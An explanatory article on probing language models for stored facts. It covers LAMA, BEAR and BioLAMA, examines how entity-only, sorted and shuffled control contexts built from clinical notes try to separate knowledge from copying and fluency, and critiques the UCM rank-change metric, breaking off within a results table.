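# Separating factual content from general language ability in probing contexts: knowledge-only, shuffled and synthetic controls

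## What does a knowledge probe measure, and why is text added around it?

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict missing words. Training adjusts the numbers inside the program, called weights, and stores some facts in them. For example, a model that has processed enough text about Dante will finish "Dante was born in" with "Florence". A knowledge probe tests which facts a model can produce from its weights. Researchers use probes to compare models and to judge whether a model could replace a database, in medicine and other fields.

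A model can answer a probe question correctly without having stored the fact. It may instead have picked a word that usually follows such a phrase or, where a passage comes before the question, copied the answer from the passage. To tell these cases apart, researchers use control contexts, which are passages altered on purpose, for instance by deleting everything except the names of entities or by shuffling their order.

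### From a fact to a ranked list

Most probes start from a triple, a fact written as subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) used that example in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, which introduced the best-known probe, LAMA (Language Model Analysis). For each relation, they wrote a template such as "[S] was born in [O]", then filled in the subject and left the object blank to make a cloze (fill-in-the-blank) probe. The model gives each word in a fixed list of about 21,000 a probability of filling the blank, and the probe ranks the words by probability.

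The score depends on how many of the model's highest-ranked answers the researcher counts. Top-k accuracy, which Petroni and colleagues call precision at k, counts a fact as correct if the right object is among the top k answers. For "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___", BERT-large ranked Rome first and Florence, the right answer, just behind. The same ranking is scored as a miss at k = 1 and a hit at k = 5.

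BERT-large was the strongest model in that 2019 comparison. On 41 relations from the public database Wikidata, it ranked the right object first 32.3% of the time and in the top ten about 60% of the time. The rate of ranking the right object first was 74.5% for relations with one object per subject, such as capital cities, but 24.3% for relations in which many subjects pair with many objects.

### Masked models and next-word models

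BERT is a masked model. Its training hides words at random positions, and the model learns to restore them from the words on both sides. A next-word model, such as those in the GPT family, predicts each word only from the words before it. LAMA can query both kinds, but only a masked model can use the words after the blank, such as "position" in "Patrick Oboya plays in ___ position".

LAMA also restricts answers to a single token. Tokens are the units in which models process text, either whole words or pieces of words. Which names qualify depends on the model. For example, one version of BERT splits "Togo" into two tokens and another keeps it whole.

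*BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) removed both obstacles by comparing whole statements. The probe writes out one sentence for each candidate answer and takes the one to which the model assigns the highest probability as the model's answer. In the paper's example about the capital of Uganda, the log-likelihoods are −6.2 for the sentence with Kampala, −7.1 for Bandar Seri Begawan, −8.4 for Thimphu and −9.8 for Buenos Aires. The value closest to zero marks the most probable sentence, so the model's answer is correct. Because the template is identical in all four sentences, its own probability cancels out of the ranking.

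For a next-word model, the score of a sentence is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. A masked model doesn't provide these probabilities, so BEAR masks the tokens one at a time and adds up the log probability of each given the rest, which gives a pseudo-log-likelihood. When BEAR masks a piece of a word, it also masks the later pieces of that word, because a model that can see the end of "souvenir" can easily guess its beginning.

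In 2024 Llama-2-13B chose the right statement for 66.9% of BEAR's 7,731 facts and BERT-large for 19.9%, against 4.7% for random guessing. Most of that gap is probably due to size, since Llama-2-13B is nearly forty times larger; at similar sizes, masked models like BERT did slightly better. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) applied the same method to newer open models such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 and found most models overconfident, especially masked ones. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.45 for BERT-large and 0.11 for Qwen3.5-9B. A high probability on the chosen answer is therefore poor evidence that the model has stored the fact.

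### Why the score is a lower bound, and where that breaks down

Petroni and colleagues argued that a LAMA score gives only a lower bound on what a model has stored, because each template is just one way of asking for a fact. They compared this to searching a database for "is-working-for" and finding nothing because the fact is stored under "works-for". *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) notes that a model may fail on "Obama is a ___ by profession" but succeed on "Obama worked as a ___". When Wiland and colleagues replaced "The capital of [X] is [Y]" with "[Y] has its governmental seat in [X]", the smaller BERT model's accuracy fell by about 80%, while the Llama 2 models showed no drop.

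Counting only a model's top answer also misses some of its knowledge. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) describes models that name Seattle as the capital of Washington State while giving the correct answer, Olympia, a high probability. On facts from the database DBpedia, Llama-3-8B ranked the right answer first 17.2% of the time and in the top five 57.9% of the time. Some of that difference must arise because top-five scoring is more lenient, since a model that had stored only a list of Washington cities could also get Olympia into its top five.

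Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Inside-Out*. They defined a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of right and plausible wrong answers in which the right answer scores higher. For three open models, they computed this share both from the model's output probabilities and from the scores of a simple classifier, which they had trained on other facts to read the model's internal states. Measured knowledge was higher with the classifier for every model, by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the classifier scored the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

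The score is a lower bound, however, only if every correct answer comes from a stored fact, and many may not. Petroni and colleagues included a baseline that always gives the most frequent object for each relation. It scored 22.0% on the many-to-many relations, compared with 24.3% for BERT-large. In LAMA's continent relation, 72% of the answers are "Antarctica" because the relation includes a great many small islands. Other questions contain their own answer, such as which company makes the Apple Watch. To address these problems, BEAR's designers balanced the answers and removed names that gave them away. A raw LAMA score can understate what a model has stored for one set of facts and overstate it for another, and the total does not show which error is larger.

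### Why biomedical facts are harder

*Can Language Models be Biomedical Knowledge Bases?* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2021) introduced BioLAMA, the medical counterpart of LAMA. It contains 49,000 triples from three curated databases, with probes such as "Hepatitis has symptoms such as ___". The best model was trained on biomedical articles and queried with an automatically tuned prompt. It ranked a correct object first 7.28% of the time and in the top five 18.51% of the time.

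Biomedical knowledge is hard to probe for three reasons. First, the answers are longer. BioLAMA answers average 4.52 tokens, while every LAMA answer has one, so the model has to assemble a name from parts. Second, a handful of common symptoms and drugs dominate medical text, and most entities seldom appear in it. Third, a question can have many right answers. Yao, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Context Variance Evaluation of Pretrained Language Models for Prompt-based Biomedical Knowledge Probing*, count 474 symptoms for "asthmatic" in one medical database. Anyone who tests those triples one by one against the model's top five answers must record at least 469 as unknown, whatever the model has stored. Sung and colleagues avoid this by accepting any listed object, but then one lucky guess, such as "cough", counts as a success and the other 473 symptoms go untested.

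The correct answers were not very reassuring either. For four conditions, including a tumour of the pituitary region and a bone cancer, the model's first guess was "headache" or "pain". Sung and colleagues then hid the subject, leaving a prompt about symptoms that named no disease, and compared the resulting answers with the usual ones. The correlation was above 0.6 for all the language models, so the answers depended largely on the template rather than the disease.

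### Documents before the probe

Adding text began as a way to make models more useful. Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020) reasoned that a fixed number of weights cannot hold every fact in Wikipedia, so in *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* they placed a relevant paragraph before each LAMA probe. BERT-large averaged 30.5% with no context, 42.8% with a paragraph retrieved by a search system, and 63.6% with the Wikipedia snippet that LAMA pairs with each fact. Most of the gain from the retrieved paragraphs came when they contained the answer.

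Medical researchers used the same method for a different purpose, to measure stored knowledge more fairly. *Extracting Biomedical Factual Knowledge Using Pretrained Language Model and Electronic Health Record* (2022) put notes from patients' records before BioLAMA probes. Yao and colleagues extended this to published articles and further sets of notes. They expected a passage containing the subject, the target object and other relevant entities to help with rare facts and long answer lists, and varied passages to reduce the influence of any one wording.

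Adding text before the blank creates new problems. Yao and colleagues selected only passages that contain the target object. This makes top-k accuracy meaningless, since a model tends to rank highly any name it has just processed, so they instead measured how the ranking shifts as the passage grows. They also point out that a clinical note is mostly ordinary prose, and that a model's skill with that prose affects the result along with its knowledge. Kissling and colleagues defend the bare cloze probe because its short, fixed sentences keep fluency and style out of the measurement, whereas a page of added text allows both to affect it.

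### Three explanations of one correct answer

A clinical note that Yao and colleagues use shows the problem. It records discolored nasal discharge, postnasal drip and a stuffy nose, and states that the patient has no heartburn. The probe that follows is "nasal polyp has symptoms such as ___". Suppose the model correctly ranks the discharge first.

Stored knowledge would explain this if training had left a link between nasal polyps and nasal discharge in the weights. The model would then favour the discharge over unrelated complaints even without the note. The note may still have helped the model use that link. In experiments by Petroni and colleagues in 2020, adding related text sometimes corrected a wrong answer even though the text did not contain the right one.

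Copying would explain it equally well. The blank calls for a symptom, and the model could fill it with the discharge simply because the note mentions it. A model that works this way would have no basis for choosing the discharge over heartburn, which the note mentions only to rule out.

The model may instead be relying on language ability, its skill at continuing well-formed text whether or not the text is true. The name of a symptom usually follows the words "symptoms such as", and several sentences about noses make nasal words likely. The same skill would let the model name a plausible nasal symptom for a disease that does not exist.

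A single score cannot distinguish between these explanations, and more than one may apply to the same answer. Changing the input can help, because the effect should differ depending on the explanation. Deleting the prose around the names removes much of the context that language ability relies on but leaves the names available to copy. Rewriting the passage around a wrong symptom should mislead a model that copies more than it misleads a model that has stored the fact.

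### Fluent text and true text

Language ability would need no separate control if fluent models were reliably accurate ones. The usual measure of fluency is perplexity, which expresses how badly a text surprises a model. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gives to the i-th token of a text once it has processed the tokens before it. For a text of T tokens, perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of these probabilities:

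$$\text{PPL} = \left(p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_T\right)^{-1/T}$$

A model that gives every token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing each time among four equally likely tokens. Lower values mean more predictable text. Perplexity doesn't measure whether the text is true, and *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) recommends it only as a supporting measure because a fluent sentence can carry the wrong meaning. It is also an imperfect measure of fluency. Among the sample texts in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a repetitive text had one of the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed sentence with the word "carrot" in an odd place had the highest.

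Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, measured both fluency and accuracy. They trained two versions of the open model GPT-J 6B further on some 20,000 Wikipedia articles, one normally and the other with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single piece of text. Each version then wrote articles from titles alone. An automatic checker, FactScore, split the articles into small claims and computed the share that the real Wikipedia article supports. On 231 science topics, the normal version averaged 56.1% and the private version 53.6%, yet the private version often had lower perplexity, a sign of fluency. Across individual texts, low perplexity did not predict a high FactScore. Given the title "AlphaEvolve", the name of an AI system, the private version fluently described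 a video game with two types of enemies.

The gap in accuracy is small, and the checker agreed only moderately with human judges, although the human ratings also favoured the normal version. The experiment tested free writing, so it does not estimate how much of a cloze score comes from fluency. It does show that low perplexity cannot be taken as a sign that a model has its facts right.

Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, found a related gap in tests of grammar. They gave four open models pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself", and traced which words produced the difference in perplexity. The models often preferred the correct sentence, but in this task the deciding word accounted for at most half the difference, and the rest came from words that both sentences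 share.

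## How are knowledge-only, sorted and random contexts built?

To separate the effect of a passage's names from that of the surrounding prose, Yao and colleagues make three versions of each passage that keep only the names. The knowledge-only context leaves the names in their original order, the knowledge-sorted context arranges them by a fixed rule, and the knowledge-random context shuffles them. The researchers then compare a model's answers on these lists with its answers on the unaltered passage, called the real context.

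### Cutting a passage into segments

All four versions depend on cutting the passage into segments that contain one candidate answer each. For a triple such as (nasal polyp, has symptom, discolored nasal discharge), the procedure has five steps:

1. Retrieve a document that contains both the subject and the target object.
2. Mark every entity of the target's type. The target here is a symptom, so this step marks symptoms.
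3. Look up each marked entity in a medical knowledge base. Those that stand in the tested relation to the subject are correct objects, and the rest are incorrect objects.
4. Starting from the target, find the nearest marked entity to the left, then the nearest to the right, and continue outwards in turn. Cut the text at these entities so that each segment contains exactly one. If one side runs out, carry on along the other.
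5. Place the target's segment before the probe and record how the model ranks the possible answers. Add the next segment, record the ranking again, and repeat until the whole passage is in place.

The documents are 59,652 hospital notes from the MIMIC-III database, 50,000 published biomedical articles, and 50,000 outpatient notes from a local medical center. None of the tested models had been trained on the outpatient notes, which makes the comparison fairer.

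Retrieval is fairly loose, since a document can mention a disease and an unrelated symptom. The group's earlier study, *Extracting Biomedical Factual Knowledge Using Pretrained Language Model and Electronic Health Record Context*, was stricter. It used only notes in which the doctor's assessment named the tested disease and no other, and the patient's own account included the target symptom.

The labels "correct" and "incorrect" describe the disease in general, whatever the individual patient has. Yao and colleagues give shortness of breath as an example of a correct object for nasal polyp, even though the patient in their note doesn't have it. Wheeze, which the patient doesn't have either, is an incorrect object.

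The UCM (Understand-Confuse-Misunderstand) metric measures how the ranking responds to each new name, as the shares of steps at which the target rises, stays or falls.

The nasal polyp note has ten marked symptoms, numbered here in the order in which the procedure adds them:

| Segment | Side of the target | Marked symptom | Other words in the segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | centre | discolored nasal discharge | mentions of difficulty swallowing and of "no sense of smell or taste"; "on the right and on the left" |
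| S2 | left | sick feeling | "sour taste in the mouth or regurgitation, warm" |
| S3 | right | postnasal drip | "and throat clearing, and" |
| S4 | left | heartburn | "orthopnea or paroxysmal nocturnal dyspnea. There is no" |
| S5 | right | nasal stuffiness | "on the left" |
| S6 | left | hemoptysis (coughing up blood) | none |
| S7 | left | chest tightness | none |
| S8 | left | chest pain | none |
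| S9 | left | wheeze | none |
| S10 | left | shortness of breath | "in the past week. There is no" |

The text to the right of the discharge contains only two more marked symptoms, so everything after S5 comes from the left.

### Four versions of one note

In the real context, each new segment returns to its original place, so the passage grows outwards from the target in both directions. Input 0 is the bare probe, "nasal polyp has symptoms such as ___". The next four inputs are as follows, with dots for omitted prose:

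- **Input 1:** … discolored nasal discharge on the right and on the left. There is nasal polyp has symptoms such as ___.
- **Input 2:** … warm sick feeling in the chest … discolored nasal discharge … There is nasal polyp has symptoms such as ___.
- **Input 3:** … warm sick feeling … discolored nasal discharge … There is postnasal drip and throat clearing, and nasal polyp has symptoms such as ___.
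- **Input 4:** … There is no heartburn, … warm sick feeling … discolored nasal discharge … postnasal drip and throat clearing, and nasal polyp has symptoms such as ___.

These inputs are less fluent than the note. The first segment stops just before "postnasal drip", so the probe directly follows the words "There is". The join becomes grammatical only at input 5, which adds nasal stuffiness and the end of its sentence. The real context is therefore a poor substitute for fluent text in the early steps.

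The three synthetic versions contain only names. The table below shows the same note after applying the published rules. The probe follows each list. The commas are only for readability, since the method description does not specify whether punctuation is kept.

| Input | Knowledge-only | Knowledge-sorted | Knowledge-random (one possible draw) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | discolored nasal discharge | discolored nasal discharge | discolored nasal discharge |
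| 2 | sick feeling, discolored nasal discharge | discolored nasal discharge, sick feeling | discolored nasal discharge, chest pain |
| 3 | sick feeling, discolored nasal discharge, postnasal drip | discolored nasal discharge, sick feeling, postnasal drip | postnasal drip, discolored nasal discharge, chest pain |
| 4 | heartburn, sick feeling, discolored nasal discharge, postnasal drip | discolored nasal discharge, sick feeling, postnasal drip, heartburn | postnasal drip, wheeze, discolored nasal discharge, chest pain |

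The knowledge-only context follows the layout of the note, so heartburn, which comes first there, goes to the far left. The knowledge-sorted context adds the same names at the same steps but always puts the newest one at the right-hand end, next to the probe. The target stays at the far left, and each addition puts it further from the blank. Once all ten names are in place, 4 words separate the target from the probe in the knowledge-only context and 16 in the sorted one.

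The effect of sorting on the context depends on where the target appears in the document. If the target is the first marked entity, every other segment comes after it, so the sorted context is identical to the knowledge-only one. If it is the last, sorting reverses the knowledge-only order. An average over many passages therefore mixes these cases.

Yao and colleagues describe the random version in two different ways. According to the main text, the target goes in first, and each later step picks one of the remaining segments at random and inserts it at any position, as in the table above. According to a figure caption, they shuffle all the segments of the knowledge-only context once and then renumber them outwards from the target. For example, if the shuffle puts nasal stuffiness and heartburn just to the left of the discharge and hemoptysis just to the right, the second input is "heartburn,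 discolored nasal discharge". The third adds hemoptysis on the right, and the fourth adds nasal stuffiness on the left.

Both procedures can produce any final arrangement of the ten names, but they get there differently. Under the caption's rule, new names always go on the outside of the list. Under the rule in the main text, a new name can land between the target and its neighbour. The number of possible input sequences also differs. The caption's rule allows one for each shuffle:

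$$10! \approx 3.6\ \text{million}$$

The main text's rule also varies the order in which the other nine segments arrive, which multiplies the total:

$$9! \times 10! \approx 1.3\ \text{trillion}$$

Anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose between the two rules. The choice could affect the results, because the metric uses the change at each step as well as the final ranking.

### What each comparison isolates

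The four versions differ in these respects:

| Context | Entities | Other words | Position | Order of addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | all | kept | as in the document | outwards from the target |
| Knowledge-only | all | deleted | same sequence, with the gaps closed | outwards from the target |
| Knowledge-sorted | all | deleted | left to right in order of addition | same as knowledge-only |
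| Knowledge-random | all, once the last segment is in | deleted | random | target first, then random |

Comparing the real and knowledge-only contexts tests the effect of wording. At every step, both contain the same marked names in the same order, but only the real context has prose. If a model's rankings shift in the same way on both, the prose probably contributed little. If they shift differently, the cause could be the loss of fluency or of anything else removed with the deleted words.

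Comparing the knowledge-only and sorted contexts tests the effect of the names' position, because both contain the same names at every step and neither has prose. In the nasal polyp note, the patient has three of the ten marked symptoms (discharge, postnasal drip and stuffiness), and these come last, nearest the probe. A model that simply favoured the nearest names would choose all three, which could be mistaken for knowledge of nasal polyps. On the sorted list, the same model would choose shortness of breath, wheeze and chest pain.

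The sorted and random contexts differ in the position of names, the order in which they are added and the set of names present at each step. At input 4, for example, the sorted list contains sick feeling, postnasal drip and heartburn besides the target, while the random draw in the table contains chest pain, postnasal drip and wheeze. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the random version "only preserves the same object-pool", meaning the same overall set of names. Any of these three changes could therefore cause a difference in results between the two contexts.

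None of the versions keeps the prose while moving the names, so the experiment can measure the effect of position in a bare list, but not whether position matters as much in a normal passage.

### Is the deleted text really "non-knowledge"?

Yao and colleagues call the deleted words "non-knowledge" text. In the nasal polyp note, 55 of the 74 words are deleted, and many of those 55 carry medical information.

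Some are symptoms that the marking step missed. The note mentions orthopnea (breathlessness when lying down), breathlessness that wakes the patient at night, a sour taste, regurgitation, difficulty swallowing, throat clearing and a lost sense of smell or taste. None of these has its own segment, so the rule deletes them along with the prose. The lost sense of smell matters most because it is a typical symptom of nasal polyps and therefore a correct answer to the probe.

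Deletion also removes negation. The patient does not have seven of the ten marked symptoms, but after deletion heartburn and postnasal drip appear side by side with nothing to distinguish them. Medical notes often list symptoms the patient does not have. In *Evaluation of Negation Phrases in Narrative Clinical Reports*, Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues (2001) ran a simple negation detector on 42,160 hospital reports. It marked between 39% and 83% of clinical observations as absent, depending on the type of report, and 85% for both chest pain and shortness of breath. Physicians who checked a sample agreed with 97% of the detector's "absent" labels.

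The same loss causes errors in diagnostic software. *NSIDDx* (2026) describes a system for suggesting diagnoses, and its failure analysis found 26 cases in which symptoms that patients had explicitly denied were matched to medical terms without the denial. For example, "DENIED: hemoptysis" became "Hemoptysis" and counted as evidence that the patient was coughing up blood.

Even in the real context, some negations appear later than the symptoms they negate. The phrase "There is no" before shortness of breath also covers wheeze, chest pain, chest tightness and hemoptysis, but it is added only with S10. From input 6 to input 9, hemoptysis therefore appears as if the patient had it. The sick feeling enters at input 2, and its "no" is added two steps later with heartburn. If the sick feeling then drops in the ranking, either the new symptom or the new negation could be the cause.

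Whether this affects the answers depends on how a model handles negation. In the group's earlier study, one note states that a patient does "not have any fevers". When the researchers added the segment containing the target symptom to a probe about communicable diseases, the target dropped from rank 0, the top, to rank 5. They concluded that the word "not" had led the model to treat fever as a wrong answer. But they did not test the same segment without "not", and the probe as printed also contains a stray mention of "reflux disease". In another case from the study, the target symptom was in a list of absent symptoms that began "No abdominal pain, no nausea", yet adding its segment raised it from rank 25 to rank 0.

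Other research on models of that period suggests that negation often had little effect. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019) found that BERT-large's first answer to both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" was "fly". Newer models do better but still make this mistake. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) added a negation to questions that models had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?". GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in about half of these cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%.

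The problem may be that models represent negation but don't use that information reliably. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found parts of open models that process negation correctly, but simple shortcuts in later layers often override them. Disabling the components responsible for these shortcuts greatly improved accuracy. The experiments put the negation in the question, so they are only indirect evidence about a "no" in a preceding note. Still, they suggest that deleting negations could affect one model a good deal and another hardly at all.

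Losing the negations also has an advantage. In the full note, "there is" introduces symptoms the patient has, and "there is no" introduces most of those the patient does not have. A model could use these phrases to prefer postnasal drip to heartburn without having stored anything about nasal polyps. The knowledge-only context removes that clue, so a preference for postnasal drip there is somewhat better evidence of stored knowledge. The clue can also mislead, as with shortness of breath, which is a correct object even though this patient does not have it.

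It is less clear whether the knowledge-only context keeps the subject. Yao and colleagues say that this context keeps "knowledge (entities)", but their procedure marks only entities of the target's type. In the example, the target is a symptom and the subject, nasal polyp, is a disease. One version of the example ends with a sentence stating that the patient has a nasal polyp, while another stops before it. The probe always names the disease, so the model still receives the subject, but the context may lose the statement that the patient with these symptoms has this disease.

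Deletion also makes the input much shorter. In the earlier study, inputs with seven segments averaged 211 tokens, including about seven for the probe. At the BioLAMA average of 4.52 tokens per answer, seven bare names would take about 32 tokens, so deletion would remove roughly five-sixths of the context. Length alone can affect performance. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), two open models did worse as the input grew, even when whitespace replaced the irrelevant text.

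At the length of a clinical note, this is probably a minor problem. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, scored 59.1% on multiple-choice exam questions with no filler and 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text. The same amount of whitespace lowered the score to 36.0%, but at 2,048 tokens whitespace had no such effect. The contexts in the earlier biomedical study were about a tenth of that length.

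Distance is more likely to matter. In the complete nasal polyp note, 20 words separate the target from the probe, compared with 4 in the knowledge-only context. Kassner and Schütze placed a plausible wrong name before the probe, as in "Prussia? Munich is located in ___". This lowered BERT-large's accuracy by 59.9 percentage points on the largest group of facts, all of which it had originally answered correctly. With 20 short neutral sentences between the name and the probe, the drop was 41.2 points, but for birthplaces the extra distance made almost no difference. Deleting the prose between a name and the blank may therefore make the model more likely to copy that name.

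The positions of words can carry information too. In *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026) trained small models and tested their grammar with and without function words such as "the" and "of". Accuracy fell further when they deleted these words than when they left them in place but blocked the models from using them, apparently because deletion also removed useful information about position.

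Closing the gaps also puts words next to each other that were apart in the original text. In the knowledge-only version of the medical note, "nasal stuffiness" can run directly into "nasal polyp", the first words of the probe. Dickinson (2026), in *Stop Removing Stopwords*, describes a parallel effect in legal texts, where deleting common words turns "Secretary of the Treasury" into "Secretary Treasury" and makes the Constitution's Privileges and Immunities Clause indistinguishable from its Privileges or Immunities Clause. The parallel is limited because Dickinson's classifiers count short sequences of words and work quite differently from language models.

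Deletion also leaves a clue in that example. The name of the disease and the names of all three symptoms the patient has contain "nasal", but none of the names of the other seven marked symptoms do. A model could pick the right three from this overlap, without any prose and without having stored any facts about nasal polyps.

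## What did the comparison of these contexts find?

Yao and colleagues report that their results changed little when they deleted the prose from a passage or sorted the remaining names, but were unstable when they shuffled the names. Taken at face value, this means the names in a clinical note affect a model's answers far more than the sentences around them. However, the paper gives the result in two sentences, with no separate scores for any of the four contexts, and its main metric, UCM, has serious faults.

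### Rank change

UCM starts from rank change, the number of places an entity moves in the model's list of answers when the researchers add one segment:

$$\text{rank change} = \text{rank after} - \text{rank before}$$

A negative number is therefore a rise towards the top. In the paper's worked example, the researchers add the fifth segment of the nasal polyp note, and the names move as follows:

| Entity | Rank before | Rank after | Rank change |
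|---|---|---|---|
| Target object | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Newly added object | 20 | 2 | −18 |
| Another correct object | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| An incorrect object | 3 | 10 | +7 |
| A second incorrect object | 5 | 6 | +1 |

Yao and colleagues average the changes within each group, so the incorrect objects fall by four places here. They expect this pattern from a model that has stored the facts. When a new correct symptom appears, the other correct symptoms should rise with it and the incorrect ones should fall.

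### What the earlier study found

The group first tried rank change in 2022, in *Extracting Biomedical Factual Knowledge Using Pretrained Language Model and Electronic Health Record*. The researchers had 18,867 notes from one hospital system, and 7,358 of them mentioned one of 240 diseases in their database. The database lists about 14 symptoms per disease, and the notes mentioned 17.9% of these symptoms on average.

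They tested seven masked models. In the names below, "PM" means further training on biomedical articles from PubMed, "M3" further training on MIMIC-III hospital notes, and "Voc" a vocabulary learned from PubMed. BioBERT is a version of BERT trained further on biomedical articles. Each cell gives the percentage of probes with a correct symptom in first place, then in the top five:

| Model | No context | Target's segment only | Average over all context lengths |
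|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1.3 / 16.1 | 10.8 / 22.6 | 6.9 / 19.8 |
| BioBERT | 10.0 / 28.9 | 22.8 / 51.7 | 12.4 / 38.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | 11.0 / 21.8 | 11.9 / 33.7 | 10.4 / 28.8 |
| RoBERTa-base-PM | 9.4 / 24.3 | 17.2 / 46.2 | 10.0 / 33.8 |
| RoBERTa-base-PM-Voc | 13.4 / 28.1 | 21.3 / 44.7 | 11.9 / 32.4 |
| RoBERTa-base-PM-M3 | 10.6 / 28.5 | 14.1 / 38.1 | 9.0 / 29.1 |
| RoBERTa-base-PM-M3-Voc | 10.2 / 27.3 | 14.2 / 33.6 | 7.4 / 23.3 |

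Every model did best with the target's segment alone. The researchers acknowledge that copying would produce the same result, since the target is the only marked symptom in that segment. Most of the gain disappeared once the context included other symptoms. The researchers write that context gave much better results than no context, but averaged over all lengths, four of the seven models ranked a correct symptom first less often with context than without it.

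The rank changes are more informative. These are BioBERT's averages:

| Group | After a correct symptom | After an incorrect symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Target symptom | −2.071 | +1.042 |
| Newly added symptom | −12.69 | −6.053 |
| Correct symptoms in the note | −5.625 | +1.061 |
| Incorrect symptoms in the note | +0.231 | −2.021 |

The changes went in the same directions in all seven models. Newly added symptoms always rose, which the researchers attributed to the models' tendency to repeat names from the context. But correct symptoms rose two to four times as much as incorrect ones, and the target rose after a correct symptom and fell after an incorrect one. The researchers concluded that the models could distinguish correct symptoms from incorrect ones.

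Displacement may explain part of this pattern. A new name that moves above the target pushes it down one place, whatever the model has stored about the disease. Across the seven models, the target fell by 0.4 to 1.0 places after an incorrect symptom, so displacement could account for much of the fall. It cannot explain the rise after a correct symptom, because a correct symptom also takes up a place.

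That rise could still come from links among the symptoms themselves. Cough, fever and sore throat often appear together in medical text, so adding one may make the others more likely whichever disease the probe names. Changing the disease while keeping the note the same would help separate this effect from knowledge of the disease, but the study did not include this test. The concern is realistic because Sung and colleagues had found that models often gave similar answers when the prompt named no disease.

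The study also treated every rank worse than 25 as 25, which limits how far a symptom can appear to fall. For BERT-base, incorrect symptoms had an average rank of 23.3, close to that limit. This may be why their ranks barely changed when a correct symptom appeared.

### How UCM turns rank changes into a score

To calculate UCM, Yao and colleagues keep only the steps that add a correct object. Out of these N steps, the shares at which the target rose, stayed in place or fell give the Understand (U), Confuse (C) and Misunderstand (M) scores:

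$$U = \frac{N_{\text{rose}}}{N}, \qquad C = \frac{N_{\text{stayed}}}{N}, \qquad M = \frac{N_{\text{fell}}}{N}$$

The three add up to 1. The metric has two versions. The per-fact version, which the paper calls knowledge-level UCM, covers the facts of one relation, such as disease and symptom, and replaces top-k accuracy. The per-model version, used to compare models, pools the contexts for every relation in a database. The paper does not explain how the per-fact version combines several steps for the same fact.

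The labels suggest more than the counts measure, and Confuse is the clearest example. A target already in first place cannot rise, so a model that ranks the right answer first at every step scores 0 for Understand and 1 for Confuse. A model that ranks the right answer ten-thousandth at every step gets the same scores. A limit like the earlier study's rank of 25 would make this worse, because any movement below the limit would also count as no change. The main paper does not say whether it kept that limit.

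Misunderstand has a different problem. When a new correct symptom overtakes the target, the target falls, although both answers are right. The earlier study calls such a fall "reasonable", but UCM counts it against the model. One of that study's own examples, a note used with a probe about virus diseases, shows the effect. Ranks there start at 0, and the last column applies the UCM rules:

| Segment added | Its symptom | Rank of the new symptom | Target's rank | UCM label |
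|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | the target | 0 | 25 → 0 | Understand, if counted |
| S2 | correct | 0 | 0 → 6 | Misunderstand |
| S3 | correct | 4 | 6 → 7 | Misunderstand |
| S4 | incorrect | 25 | 7 → 5 | left out |
| S5 | incorrect | 25 | 5 → 5 | left out |
| S6 | correct | 0 | 5 → 5 | Confuse |
| S7 | incorrect | 25 | 5 → 5 | left out |

The researchers present this case as evidence that the model has the relevant knowledge, because it ranked the new correct symptoms at 0, 4 and 0 and all the incorrect ones at 25. Not counting the first step, UCM gives two Misunderstands, one Confuse and no Understand. After that first step, the target rose only when the researchers added an incorrect symptom, a step that UCM excludes.

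It is unclear whether the first step counts. The object added there is the target itself, which is a correct object, so the rule as written seems to include the step. But a rise there may just be copying. Including the step would raise the Understand score most for notes with few other correct symptoms.

UCM also leaves out the comparison between correct and incorrect symptoms. The earlier rank changes suggested stored knowledge because the target moved in opposite directions after the two kinds of symptoms. A model that moved the target up after any symptom would score perfectly on Understand, even though it could not tell correct symptoms from incorrect ones. Because UCM counts only the direction of each change, a rise from rank 20 to 19 has the same weight as a rise from 20 to 1.

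### Scores in the main study

The main study tested 12 masked models, all from 2018 to 2020, and averaged its results over the three document collections. Its rank-change table covers three models and adds no new evidence. The table repeats the earlier study's figures with fewer decimal places, although the main study used a much larger set of documents. For BioBERT, the target's rank again changes by −2.07 after a correct object and +1.04 after an incorrect one.

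The accuracy and UCM scores below are percentages. The UCM columns show the Understand, Confuse and Misunderstand scores, in that order, for contexts built around the target. The paper has no accuracy or per-fact scores for the three BlueBERT models, which are versions of BERT trained on medical text.

| Model | Top five, no context | Top five, with context | Per-fact UCM | Per-model UCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
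| BERT-base | 57.0 | 68.0 | 11.9 / 78.7 / 9.4 | 20.5 / 73.0 / 6.0 |
| BERT-large | 0.9 | 66.5 | 15.8 / 73.8 / 10.3 | 19.9 / 75.0 / 4.5 |
| BioBERT | 63.9 | 88.1 | 32.8 / 42.7 / 24.3 | 32.0 / 58.4 / 9.5 |
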